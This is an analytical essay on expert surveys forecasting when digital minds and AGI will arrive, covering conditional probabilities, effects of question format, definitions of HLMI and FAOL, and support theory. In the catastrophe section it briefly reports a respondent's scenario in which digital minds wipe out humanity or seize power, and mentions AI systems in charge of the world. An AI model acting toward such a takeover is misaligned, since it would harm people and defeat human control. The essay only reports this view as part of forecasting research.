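Dividing the medians gives 30/80 = 37.5% for both groups, but the median of the conditional answers is 30% in group A and 45% in group B. A reader who sees only the medians for the two questions cannot distinguish the groups.

The better method is to divide each respondent's "before AGI" answer by their "ever" answer and then take the median of those ratios. Caviola and Saad state that their data and analysis scripts are available online, but they did not include this calculation in their report. The calculation would also help with the ambiguity in the wording, because anybody whose "before AGI" answer is higher than their "ever" answer either made a mistake or read the ordering question conditionally.

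Means are easier to combine, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The mean answers were 30.7% for "before AGI" and 70.7% for creation, which leaves 40% for a tie or a later arrival and about 29% for "never". If digital minds are created, the probability that they come before AGI is then 30.7/70.7, or about 43%. (The two questions had 64 and 66 answers, a difference too small to matter much.) This forecast comes from averaging everyone's probabilities into one set, so we can infer little from it about a typical respondent.

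The median chance of "never" was 27% when inferred from the creation question, but 20% when respondents saw "never" as an option next to three types of digital mind. About 70% of respondents gave answers to the two questions that were within five points of being perfectly consistent. Thinking about particular types may have made digital minds easier to imagine. One respondent wrote that the questions about types had made them think their earlier answer on whether digital minds are possible was too low. If the chance of "never" is 20%, the conditional probability of "before AGI" is 27.5/80, or about 34%. The published averages therefore support anything from about 34% to 43%, or 27.5% if everyone read the question conditionally. All of these are below half, though the higher ones are not far below it.

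### How the median date moves

The same division applies to the forecasts by year. In the table, the column for futures with digital minds shows each published median divided by 73%. The last column is for the catastrophe example explained below the table.

| | Published median | Only futures with digital minds | No preventing catastrophe (invented risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 20% | 27% | 20% |
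| By 2040 | 40% | 55% | 42% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 68% | 54% |
| By 2100 | 65% | 89% | 76% |
| Year in which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | about 2038 | about 2046 |

Leaving out the futures without digital minds moves the year when their probability reaches 50% from 2050 to about 2038, assuming the probability rises in a straight line between 2030 and 2040. The same beliefs can be described as "a 50% chance of digital minds by 2050" or as "if digital minds ever arrive, a 50% chance that they arrive by 2038". With the mean forecasts, the shift is even larger, from about 2054 to about 2037.

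### Futures in which a catastrophe comes first

The forecasts for each year are also lower because a catastrophe might prevent digital minds, which was the barrier respondents mentioned most often. In their post about the survey, Caviola and Saad describe the dates as sensitive to both AI timelines and the chance of such a catastrophe. If a catastrophe in 2035 permanently prevents digital minds, that future counts as one without digital minds in every forecast for 2035 or later, even if developers would otherwise have succeeded in 2036.

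For the table, suppose that a catastrophe has prevented digital minds in 2% of futures by 2030, 5% by 2040, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. Leaving those futures out raises the chance that digital minds exist by 2100 from 65% to 76% (65 of the remaining 85), but hardly changes the forecast for 2030.

This condition rules out fewer futures than the condition that digital minds arrive at some point, because digital minds might never arrive even without a catastrophe. They might be impossible, people might decide against creating them, or nobody might have a reason to create them. The average answers put a rough limit on how much catastrophes can affect the ordering question. On average, respondents gave an 86.4% chance that digital minds are possible and a 70.7% chance that they will ever exist, which leaves 15.7 points for digital minds that are possible but never arrive. Even if catastrophes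 accounted for all of these points, leaving them out would raise the mean answer to the ordering question only from 30.7% to about 36%.

It also matters which catastrophes a question excludes. One respondent thought that a single consumer graphics card would be able to run a human-level AGI, and that millions of such digital minds would probably soon wipe out humanity or permanently take power from it. Because that catastrophe comes after digital minds, "assume that there is no catastrophe" would exclude this future, while a condition that excludes only catastrophes that prevent digital minds would keep it. Loss of control over AI might not prevent digital minds either, since another argument was that AI systems in charge of the world might create them out of curiosity. Caviola and Saad suggest that future surveys could ask for forecasts on the assumption that no "preemptive" catastrophe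 happens, which would exclude only those that prevent digital minds.

The catastrophe condition can also mislead people who compare dates from different surveys. In the PRISM interview, Chace compared the digital-minds dates with what he remembered of Katja Grace's surveys and suggested that consciousness would come slightly later. The 50% year for HLMI in her 2023 round was 2047, three years before the 50% year for digital minds. But Grace's team told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and Caviola and Saad did not. A straight line between Caviola and Saad's medians for 2040 and 2050 gives digital minds a 47% chance by 2047. If catastrophes had prevented digital minds in 6% of futures by then, leaving those futures out would raise the chance to 47/94, or 50%, and close the gap. The surveys differ in other ways too, so this isn't evidence that the two will arrive together,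 but a three-year gap is too small to support a conclusion about which will come first.

### The 89% headline

In their summary, Caviola and Saad count 89% of respondents as judging "before AGI" unlikely. That must be 57 of the 64 who answered. The 89% is a share of people, though it is easy to mistake for a probability. It isn't clear whether the 57 include anyone who answered exactly 50%.

The headline probably counts some answers of exactly 50% as "unlikely", though the evidence is mixed. For the creation question, the same summary gives the share of people who answered "less than 50%", so Caviola and Saad may have used that cutoff for both questions, which would exclude answers of exactly 50%. But the spread of the answers suggests otherwise. The interquartile range was 40 points, so if the lowest quarter of answers ended at 10%, the highest quarter began at 50%. About 16 people would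 then have answered 50% or more, and the 57 would have to include some who answered exactly 50%. The lowest quarter could instead have ended below 10% and the highest begun below 50%, for example at 5% and 45%. That seems less likely, because people like round numbers and the report describes a cluster around 50%.

Someone can answer below 50% and still expect digital minds to come first if they come at all. A person who gives creation a 73% chance and answers the ordering question with 45% belongs to the 89%, but thinks that digital minds, if they are created, will probably come before AGI, with a chance of about 62% (45/73). Someone certain that no computer can ever feel anything would answer 0% and also belong to the 89%, but would have no view about which comes first, because they think only AGI is possible. The same is true of someone certain that the first AGI will be the first digital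 mind, since the two would then arrive together. When Caviola and Saad explain the result by short AGI timelines, they treat everyone in the 89% as having a view about the order, which some of them may not have.

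## Does it matter whether experts are given a year or a probability?

The format matters a lot for AGI-like milestones. AI researchers have repeatedly given much earlier dates when a question names a probability and asks for a year than when it names a year and asks for a probability. The evidence is less clear for subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues tried both formats and found no significant difference in the year by which respondents expected a 50% chance. But answers about the end of the century differed between the formats, probably in part because one didn't let respondents answer "never".

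### One forecast in two formats

A hypothetical researcher, Ana, has a settled opinion about when the first AI system with subjective experience will exist. In 2024 she thinks there is a 2% chance that one already exists. She puts the chance at 10% by 2029, 20% by 2034, 50% by 2055 and 75% by 2100. She gives another 5% to dates after 2100 and 20% to it never happening.

Ana would answer fixed-year questions about 2024, 2034 and 2100 with 2%, 20% and 75%, and fixed-probability questions about 10% and 50% with 2029 and 2055. All five answers lie on one curve, so you couldn't tell from a plot that they came from two formats. But Ana has no correct answer to a fixed-probability question about 90%, because her probability never rises above 80%. She would have to skip it, enter a very distant year, or answer as if the event were certain to happen eventually.

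Most respondents probably have less settled views than Ana. They may form an opinion only when they read the question, and the numbers in it may influence them. Asking the same person in both formats would be a poor test of this, because people who remember their first answers can make their second answers match. The surveys therefore give each respondent one format at random and compare the groups.

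### Fitting a curve to three answers

Researchers can compare the groups directly only where both formats happen to cover the same point. Any other comparison relies on the curves fitted to each person's three answers, such as the gamma curves that AI Impacts uses. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the 2023 AI Impacts data and found that these curves often misrepresent individuals. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. The method picks the curve with the smallest total squared error:

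Σ (p − q)²

Here p is a probability that the respondent gave, and q is the fitted curve's probability for the same year. This measure treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than one near 50%, although the miss near 99% changes the odds much more. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1. The fitted curve gave it 99.98%, or about 5,000 to 1. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But when he replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

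Dreksler and colleagues also planned to use gamma curves but dropped them for the same reason. For each respondent, they tried up to four types of more flexible curve in turn and kept the first that matched all three answers closely, usually to within a year. The first type worked for about two thirds of respondents. None of the four worked for 109 of the 1,223 respondents, and the fitted results exclude them.

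More flexible curves still give no probability to "never". If Ana answers 2%, 20% and 75%, the curve must put the remaining 25% after 2100, although she meant only 5% to go there. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which also fitted gamma curves, acknowledges that it is strictly false to assume the event will eventually happen, and advises caution about the distant end of the curve.

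### Both formats for subjective experience

For their May 2024 survey, Dreksler and colleagues emailed 10,550 researchers chosen at random from those who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 9,407 of the emails arrived. The invitation offered the equivalent of $50 and described the topic only as AI. Of those reached, 582 researchers (6.2%) took part. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the vague invitation limits self-selection by interest in the topic, but the low response rate leaves room for other kinds of bias. The 825 US adults came from Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and the sample was representative by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

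The fixed-year group gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100. The fixed-probability group typed the years in which they thought the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The table gives the median answers, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed year: chance in 2024 | 1% (0–10%) | 5% (0–25%) |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% (5–60%) | 30% (6.5–60%) |
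| Chance by 2100 | 70% (30–95%) | 60% (24–95%) |
| Fixed probability: year for 10% | 2030 (2027–2050) | 2030 (2027–2046) |
| Year for 50% | 2050 (2034–2100) | 2050 (2034–2100) |
| Year for 90% | 2100 (2050–2175) | 2075 (2040–2150) |

To test whether the format affected the 50% year, Dreksler and colleagues took each person's 50% year from their fitted curve and compared the two groups. They found no sign of an effect (p = .882). If the format had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 88% of the time.

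This result is weaker evidence about AI researchers than it looks. The published test statistic is too large to come from the researchers alone, so the test must pool them with the public. Also, nobody in the fixed-year group named a year for a 50% probability. Their median probability was 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, so it passed 50% at some point between those two years. A straight line would put that point at about 2071, while a curve that rises quickly and then flattens could put it near 2050, where the other group's median was. The result therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curves in a period that the fixed-year questions didn't cover.

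The two formats can be compared at 2100 without fitting curves. In the fixed-probability group, at least half of the researchers expected a 90% chance by 2100 or earlier. In the fixed-year group, the median probability for 2100 was only 70%, so at most half gave 90% or more. The public's answers differ more, with a median year of 2075 for a 90% chance but a median probability of only 60% for 2100. There may also be a smaller difference in the opposite direction in the near term. A straight line through the researchers' fixed-probability medians gives about 18% by 2034, compared with the fixed-year group's 25%. If so, the fixed-year format produces a flatter forecast that is higher early and lower late, and the two formats could still agree around the middle, which is all the test examined.

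The order of the questions could also have hidden an effect. Before the forecasts, everyone had said when AI systems would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities, including subjective experience. The options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". So the people who later got the fixed-probability questions had already seen the fixed years and committed themselves to a rough date.

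### Earlier results for AGI-like milestones

AI Impacts has used both formats since 2016. Each respondent gets the same format throughout the survey, to avoid confusion. In the fixed-probability format, the probabilities are again 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year format, the questions are about 10, 20 and 50 years after the survey, or 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. (AI Impacts used 40 by mistake in an earlier round and kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.) Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-year format produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years for the fixed-year group and within 17 years for the fixed-probability group.

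The gap also appears in the raw answers to two directly comparable questions, so it isn't an artefact of the curves. According to Adamczewski, researchers asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years from then, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

The question format also affects forecasts of much more ordinary milestones. Respondents forecast when machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than people can. When asked how likely this was by 2043, they gave a median answer of 50%. When asked for the year by which the probability would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

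Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate survey they ran mostly in late 2019. Their 296 respondents had presented work at two major machine-learning conferences. The milestone was machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Fixed-probability questions led to timelines 57% shorter than fixed-year questions did, so a 40-year timeline in the fixed-year format would become about 17 years. In the statistical model that included both the survey's design and the respondents' backgrounds, question format was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

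These forecasts are old, and AI has improved enormously since 2019, so the dates are mostly of historical interest. The difference between formats should remain useful for longer, because it comes from comparing random halves of the same sample at the same time. The 17-year difference between formats in 2023 was also larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI forecast from 2022 to 2023.

It isn't clear whether the difference persisted in the AI Impacts round published in September 2026. Portfolio gives 2042 as the 50% year for HLMI, without separate figures for the two formats. It says respondents estimated the year in which the chance reaches 50%, which fits only the fixed-probability format. But Grace writes that the team keeps every version of a question in later rounds once it finds that wording affects the answers, so the new data should include both formats.

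Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether either format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. That is reasonable, but it makes the published year a compromise between two quite different forecasts. If one format were badly misleading, the published year would be wrong too.

### People who think it may never happen

Dreksler and colleagues warn that the lack of a "never" option in their fixed-probability format may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. After the questions about timing, they asked both groups how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would never exist. The researchers' median answer was 10% and their mean was about 29%. A quarter of them said 50% or more. The public was more doubtful, with a median of 25% and a mean of 37%.

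Anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance cannot correctly name a year for 90%. That includes more than half of the public and perhaps nearly half of the researchers. If they give "never" more than a 50% chance, no year is correct for 50% either. Yet almost everyone typed a year. After removing years of 9999 or later and inconsistent answers, the analysis still included 244 researchers' answers for 50% and 239 for 90%. Some people chose very distant years, which raised the mean year for 90% to 2254, compared with a median of 2100. But most of those with doubts must have chosen nearer years.

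They may have answered on the assumption that it will happen at some point. If Ana did this, she would divide all her probabilities by 0.8, and her curve would reach 50% when her real probability was only 40%, perhaps in 2047 instead of 2055. The survey's averages fit this explanation fairly well. The fixed-year group's mean probability for 2100 was 61%, and researchers on average gave a 71% chance that it would ever happen. Dividing the first by the second gives 86%, which is close to the 90% that the median fixed-probability respondent expected by 2100. (This is only a rough check, since it mixes means with medians and the figure for "ever" comes from both groups.)

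Forcing people to name a year can even change which group looks more sceptical. The public gave a higher chance than AI researchers that machines will never come to feel things, and a lower chance that they will by 2100, but its median year for a 90% chance was 25 years earlier than the researchers'. A reader who saw only the fixed-probability answers would conclude that the public was more confident.

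Letting people write "never" in the box may not help much. Grace and colleagues accepted such answers and counted them as 100 million years. Adamczewski reports that the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. If his averages use the same coding, at most about one respondent in 200 wrote "never", since a larger share would have made the mean higher. Perhaps hardly any AI researchers doubt that HLMI is possible, or perhaps people who see a box for a number tend to write a number.

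### Possible explanations

The missing "never" option can't explain the whole difference for HLMI. In the fixed-year format, the median probability for 20 years ahead was 30%. Assuming that HLMI will arrive would raise this to 50% only if respondents gave it a 40% chance of never arriving, which seems far too high for a group that so rarely wrote "never". The explanation is even less plausible for retail salespeople, because the median respondent gave a 90% chance that machines could do that job by 2073.

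Another possible explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their own estimate towards it. Fixed-year respondents see years and fixed-probability respondents see percentages, so different numbers could influence each group. In its simplest form, anchoring doesn't explain the HLMI results very well. The middle of the three years was 20 years ahead, exactly where the median fixed-probability respondent put the 50% point, so a pull towards it should not have made fixed-year respondents' forecasts later.

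A more plausible version is that people treat the three years as a hint about the range of sensible answers. They give a low probability to the first year, a moderate one to the second and a high one to the third. Their answers would then depend heavily on which years were used. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey the middle year was ten years away, while for HLMI it was twenty. This might have made the fixed-year forecasts for subjective experience earlier, and so cancelled out the effect seen in the AGI surveys.

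People may also be more reluctant to write a high percentage than to name an early year. Giving a 70% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task within 20 years looks like a bold claim that one might have to defend. Naming the year by which the chance reaches 50% feels more routine, even if that year implies an equally bold belief.

No one has properly tested any of these explanations on forecasts of AI dates. The random assignment shows that the format changes people's answers, but the formats differ in several ways at once, so it can't show which difference is responsible. Zhang and colleagues used two sets of years, one ending at 50 for new respondents and one ending at 40 for people who had taken part in 2016, but the two groups also got different definitions of the milestone.

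The closest evidence is a 2023 study by Karger and others, cited by Grace and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Those who first saw example odds of unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. So supplied numbers can greatly change forecasts about AI, at least when the respondents are not specialists and the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might make them less susceptible.

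### Comparing dates from different formats

A date for digital minds is comparable with a date for AGI only if both come from the same question format. The 50% years of 2050 for digital minds and 2047 for HLMI come from different formats, because Caviola and Saad used only fixed-year questions for their dated forecasts, while the HLMI date combines fixed-year and fixed-probability answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the fixed-probability questions put HLMI at 2040, ten years before digital minds, and the fixed-year questions put it at 2057. Comparing only fixed-year answers therefore puts digital minds seven years before HLMI, rather than three years after it.

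Dreksler and colleagues' survey allows a closer comparison because it sampled authors from the same six venues and publication year as the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only seven months later. The table uses the researchers' raw median answers. AI Impacts respondents gave a number of years, which the table adds to 2023.

| | HLMI | AI system with subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability: year for 10% | 2028 | 2030 |
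| Year for 50% | 2043 | 2050 |
| Year for 90% | 2073 | 2100 |
| Fixed year: chance about ten years ahead | 10% (by 2033) | 25% (by 2034) |

In the fixed-probability format, HLMI comes first at every probability level. In the fixed-year format, researchers thought an AI system with subjective experience was considerably more likely than HLMI within about a decade. Neither half of the table shows whether experts expect digital minds or AGI first, because HLMI is a more demanding milestone than AGI and researchers were asked to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science only in the HLMI question. But those differences are the same in both formats, so they can't explain why the order changes.

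A year's position among the dates in a question might affect the answers. Ten years ahead was the first of three dates for HLMI but the second of three for subjective experience. If respondents tend to give the first date a low probability and the second a moderate one, some of the gap between 10% for HLMI and 25% for subjective experience comes from the layout of the questions, not from which of the two researchers expect sooner.

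## How much does the order depend on what counts as AGI?

Whether digital minds or AGI looks more likely to come first can depend on how AGI is defined. The date AI researchers give for machines that can do every job is more than half a century later than the date they give for machines that can do every task. If the published forecasts for digital minds stay fixed, moving AGI from the earlier date to the later one raises the chance that digital minds come first from roughly 39% to roughly 56%, under the assumptions below.

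### What respondents found unclear

One respondent called Caviola and Saad's definition of AGI a huge source of ambiguity. This respondent had interpreted "almost all" tasks in the definition as 99% of US jobs.

Reading the phrase this way replaces tasks with jobs, which can make the definition much harder to meet. Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks, and a system fails at one task in each job. It can do 95% of all tasks but no whole job. A respondent who counts tasks might call this system an AGI, while one who counts jobs would say AGI is still far off.

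Another respondent pointed out that "matches or outperforms" could mean either that a system is able to do the work or that it is actually doing it in the economy. The second reading gives a later date, because employers, regulators and customers take time to change. In Caviola and Saad's median forecasts, the chance that digital minds exist rises by about two percentage points a year during the 2030s, so each year of delay adds about two points to the chance that digital minds come first. If it were certain that AI would become able to do the work in 2033 but start doing it only in 2043, someone who shares those forecasts should put the chance that digital minds come first at 26% on the first reading and 43% on the second.

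The definition also requires a single system ("an AI system"). One comment was that AGI timelines depend on whether developers reach AGI through agents, tool-like systems, systems that only answer questions, or brain emulation. A collection of specialised tools might together do nearly all valuable work without any one of them qualifying as AGI. A related comment was that companies have an incentive to build systems that broadly outperform humans, but will build one that does so at almost all tasks only if that is efficient. On a strict reading, AGI could therefore arrive long after machines can do most jobs, or never.

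### Definitions in other surveys

Other surveys define similar milestones quite differently.

| Survey and milestone | What machines must do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Caviola and Saad: AGI | Almost all economically valuable tasks | Match or outperform humans |
| AI Impacts: HLMI | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AI Impacts: FAOL | Every occupation | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
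| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 survey | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do them |
| Cybernews, 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside the original training | At least as well as a well-trained person |

HLMI is harder to reach than Caviola and Saad's AGI because machines must do every task and also be cheaper than people. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls it a very high bar and stresses that it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks. The Cybernews definition is much easier to satisfy. It doesn't require a system to do almost everything, and one that reasons and writes well but can't lift a box might meet it.

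So if one person with settled views answered all these questions, they should probably put the Cybernews milestone first, then AGI as Caviola and Saad define it, then HLMI. FAOL's place in the order is surprising.

### Tasks and occupations

The AI Impacts definitions of HLMI and FAOL share most of their text. Both include instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

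Taken literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks. The FAOL definition is also slightly more lenient, because it requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, so it can be met before anyone builds them.

Respondents put FAOL far later than HLMI in every round. In the table, the years for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for December 2024 come from Portfolio. The last column shows the number of years until FAOL divided by the number of years until HLMI.

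| Round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap in years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has narrowed since 2022 because both dates moved closer. In the latest round, FAOL was about four times as far away as HLMI, a slightly higher ratio than before, so researchers don't seem to be starting to see the two as the same event.

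This is strong evidence about wording because different people answered the two questions. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post that quotes the results page, confirms that some participants got the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. AI Impacts assigns such variants at random, and the 2023 groups had 1,714 and 774 members, so chance differences between the groups can't plausibly explain a 69-year gap.

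The fitted curves don't explain the gap either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, gives the raw median answers for FAOL as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The median researcher asked about occupations therefore gave only a 10% chance by 2066, by which time the combined forecast of those asked about tasks had passed 50%.

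### Testing the explanations

According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 round still considers the gap unexplained but thinks the different definitions and questions may contribute. The published figures allow some rough tests of the possible explanations.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, but this probably explains a small part of the gap at most. In the 2023 round, the forecast probability of FAOL reached 10% in 2037. A straight line between the two published points for HLMI (10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047) gives about 30% for the same year. If the instruction explained the whole gap, respondents would have to expect disruption to prevent automation in two thirds of the futures in which machines would otherwise have managed it by 2037, and hardly anyone believes disruption is that likely.

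If respondents were thinking of adoption, the word "occupation" may be why, since it brings to mind employers, licences and unions in a way that "task" does not. But a fixed delay between feasibility and adoption would move the whole forecast later by the same number of years, whereas FAOL was 10 years behind HLMI at the 10% level and 69 years behind at the 50% level. To explain both gaps, adoption would have to be fairly quick in futures where AI advances quickly and take most of a century in the others, which is possible but more specific than the belief that adoption takes time.

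In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. This idea and the one about adoption came partly from the team's experience of testing its questions. (Grace describes the method: test respondents take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means.) If physical work were the main obstacle, respondents should name manual jobs as the last to go. The survey asked them to write in an occupation that they expected to be among the last, and the largest categories were:

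| Category of occupation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Surgeons and dentists work with their hands, but most of these jobs are mainly mental, and none of the categories is a building or repair trade. The forecasts for single tasks fit this too, since researchers gave machines a 50% chance of wiring a new house within 17 years, well before HLMI. The write-in answers are imperfect evidence because the respondents were AI researchers, and people may name jobs close to their own. Still, the answers are evidence against the idea that robots' clumsiness explains the late dates.

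That leaves the five questions about particular jobs that came before the FAOL question. Four asked about named occupations, from truck driver to AI researcher, and the fifth asked when a job that the respondent had named as one of the last to be automated would be automated. Respondents who had just given a date for that job could not consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. People who got the HLMI question were not asked about particular jobs first, and may have imagined a typical task instead of the hardest one.

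There is a hint of this in the HLMI answers. The preprint reports a 50% chance that AI will solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each), within 27 years. That is three years later than the 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because machines could be better mathematicians than people and still fail at problems that have defeated people, and the HLMI question had its no-disruption instruction. But it is odd to expect machines to surpass humans at everything, including mathematics, before they solve one such problem. Some respondents probably didn't have research mathematics in mind when they read "every task".

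### Support theory

Psychologists have a theory of why listing the parts of something changes its judged probability. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. They weigh the support s(A) that comes to mind for one description against the support s(B) for the alternative:

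P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the specific cases a description covers usually brings to mind more reasons to think it's true. For example, people tend to think death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" is more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing.

For FAOL, suppose a respondent starts with equal support for two claims, "machines can do every job by 2060" and "there is at least one job they can't do by then". The judged chance of the first is then 50%. If thinking about surgeons, AI researchers and another job that seems especially hard to automate triples the support for the second claim, the judged chance of the first falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

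The theory predicts the right direction only if the list mainly makes people think of ways machines could fall short. The list could also have drawn their attention to how soon machines will replace truck drivers, which would support A. The shortcomings should matter more for a milestone that requires every job to be automated, because a single job that machines can't do is enough to delay it.

Suppose five difficult jobs each have an 80% chance of being automatable by 2060. The chance that all five will be is about 33% (0.8⁵) if they are independent, but 80% if they all depend on the same breakthrough. A respondent who considers one representative job and answers 80% for all five has assumed, probably without noticing, that they will become automatable together.

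Thinking about examples therefore seems the most promising explanation proposed, though it is far from established. Everyone who got the FAOL question saw the list of occupations first, so the survey can't separate the effect of the list from that of the word "occupation". It also seems unlikely that five preliminary questions would multiply a forecast by four.

It is also unclear which date to trust more. When a milestone requires every case, it is good practice to consider the hardest ones, which favours FAOL. But Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median area got there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The projection ignores acceleration, but it also describes only the median area, and a milestone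 that covers every area can't be reached until the slowest one gets there.

The ordering question might have a milder version of the same problem. The survey asked for five dated forecasts of digital minds and none of AGI, so respondents may have thought harder about what could delay digital minds. If thinking about obstacles makes a milestone seem further away, this would have made digital minds seem late relative to AGI and lowered the answers. There is no data on whether this happened.

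### From two timelines to an order

A survey can also avoid asking about the order. Researchers can use one forecast for digital minds and another for AGI to calculate limits on the chance that digital minds come first.

Pick any year t. If digital minds exist by then and AGI doesn't, digital minds came first. The chance of that situation is at least the chance that digital minds exist by t minus the chance that AGI does, because AGI can remove at most its own probability. So:

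P(digital minds first) ≥ P(digital minds by t) − P(AGI by t)

This holds for every year, so the year with the largest difference gives the most informative limit. It also holds however the two arrivals influence each other. For example, someone who gives digital minds a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and AGI a 20% chance must give digital minds at least a 30% chance of coming first. Swapping the roles gives an upper limit. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2040 and digital minds a 40% chance must give at least a 45% chance that only AGI will have arrived by then, so they can give digital minds at most a 55% chance of coming first.

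These limits are often too wide to be useful. To get a single number, one has to assume something about how the arrivals are related, and the simplest assumption is that they are independent. Then each possible arrival date for digital minds counts in proportion to the chance that AGI has not arrived by that date:

P(digital minds first) = Σ (rise in P(digital minds) over a period) × (1 − average P(AGI) over that period)

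The table applies this to Caviola and Saad's median forecasts for digital minds and to three invented AGI timelines. The short timeline reaches a 50% chance of AGI in 2033, the HLMI-like one in 2042 and the FAOL-like one in 2098. The 2042 and 2098 dates come from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey round, two months before Caviola and Saad's survey began. The other AGI figures are plausible values chosen to fit those dates.

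| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Digital minds first, if independent | Possible range under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds (published medians) | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% | | |
| Short AGI timeline | 35% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 28% | 4.5–55% |
| HLMI-like timeline | 20% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 39% | 4.5–73% |
| FAOL-like timeline | 5% | 12% | 20% | 51% | 56% | 30–73% |

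Each AGI timeline starts at 0% in 2025, when the median for digital minds was 4.5%. All the curves are straight lines between the dates. In the HLMI-like row, the chance that digital minds exist rises by 20 points during the 2030s, while the chance that AGI exists averages 32.5%. So 67.5% of those 20 points, or 13.5, count as digital minds coming first. Adding the other periods gives 4.5 + 13.95 + 13.5 + 4.25 + 3 = 39.2%. The calculation ignores digital minds that first arrive after 2100, which would add at most four points in the last row and less than one in the others. The 73% at the top of two ranges is the median chance that digital minds will ever exist.

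The short timeline gives almost exactly the survey's median answer of 27.5%. This fits the suggestion that respondents expected AGI soon, though other combinations of beliefs would give the same number.

The FAOL-like row is more informative because its lower limit is 30%. Someone who shares the median forecasts for digital minds and expects AGI as late as researchers expect FAOL can't consistently answer 27.5%, however strongly they think one arrival depends on the other. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents must therefore have had something much earlier in mind, unless their forecasts for digital minds were well below the median. This is as one would hope, since "almost all" tasks excludes the last few difficult ones that make FAOL late. FAOL is a poor substitute for their AGI, so the row is useful mainly for showing how much a change of wording can affect the expected order.

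The answer also depends on how a person's probability for AGI is spread around the 50% year. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected AGI either soon or not for a long time. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2032 and otherwise expects it in 2070. The chance that digital minds exist is 24% by 2032 and 56% by 2070, so this person would put the chance that they come first at 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 56%, or about 37%. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2032 would answer 24%. Both would give 2032 as the year by which AGI is more likely than not.

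### When the two arrivals go together

It is unrealistic to treat the arrival dates of digital minds and AGI as independent. Faster chips, more investment or better training methods would bring both dates forward, and a war or a strict moratorium on AI would delay both. Caviola and Saad's respondents largely agreed that factors such as progress in agency or robotics would make both digital minds and AGI more likely.

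This can raise or lower the chance that digital minds come first, depending on which timeline is ahead. Suppose the speed of AI progress alone determined when both technologies arrive. In the fastest tenth of futures, both would arrive by the dates at which their forecasts reach 10%, and the same would hold for other percentages. Luck could no longer put the slower technology ahead, so in each kind of future, the technology whose forecast reaches the corresponding probability earlier would arrive first.

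| AGI timeline | Digital minds first, if independent | Digital minds first, if a single dial controls both |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 28% | 8% |
| HLMI-like | 39% | 20% |
| FAOL-like | 56% | At least 65% |

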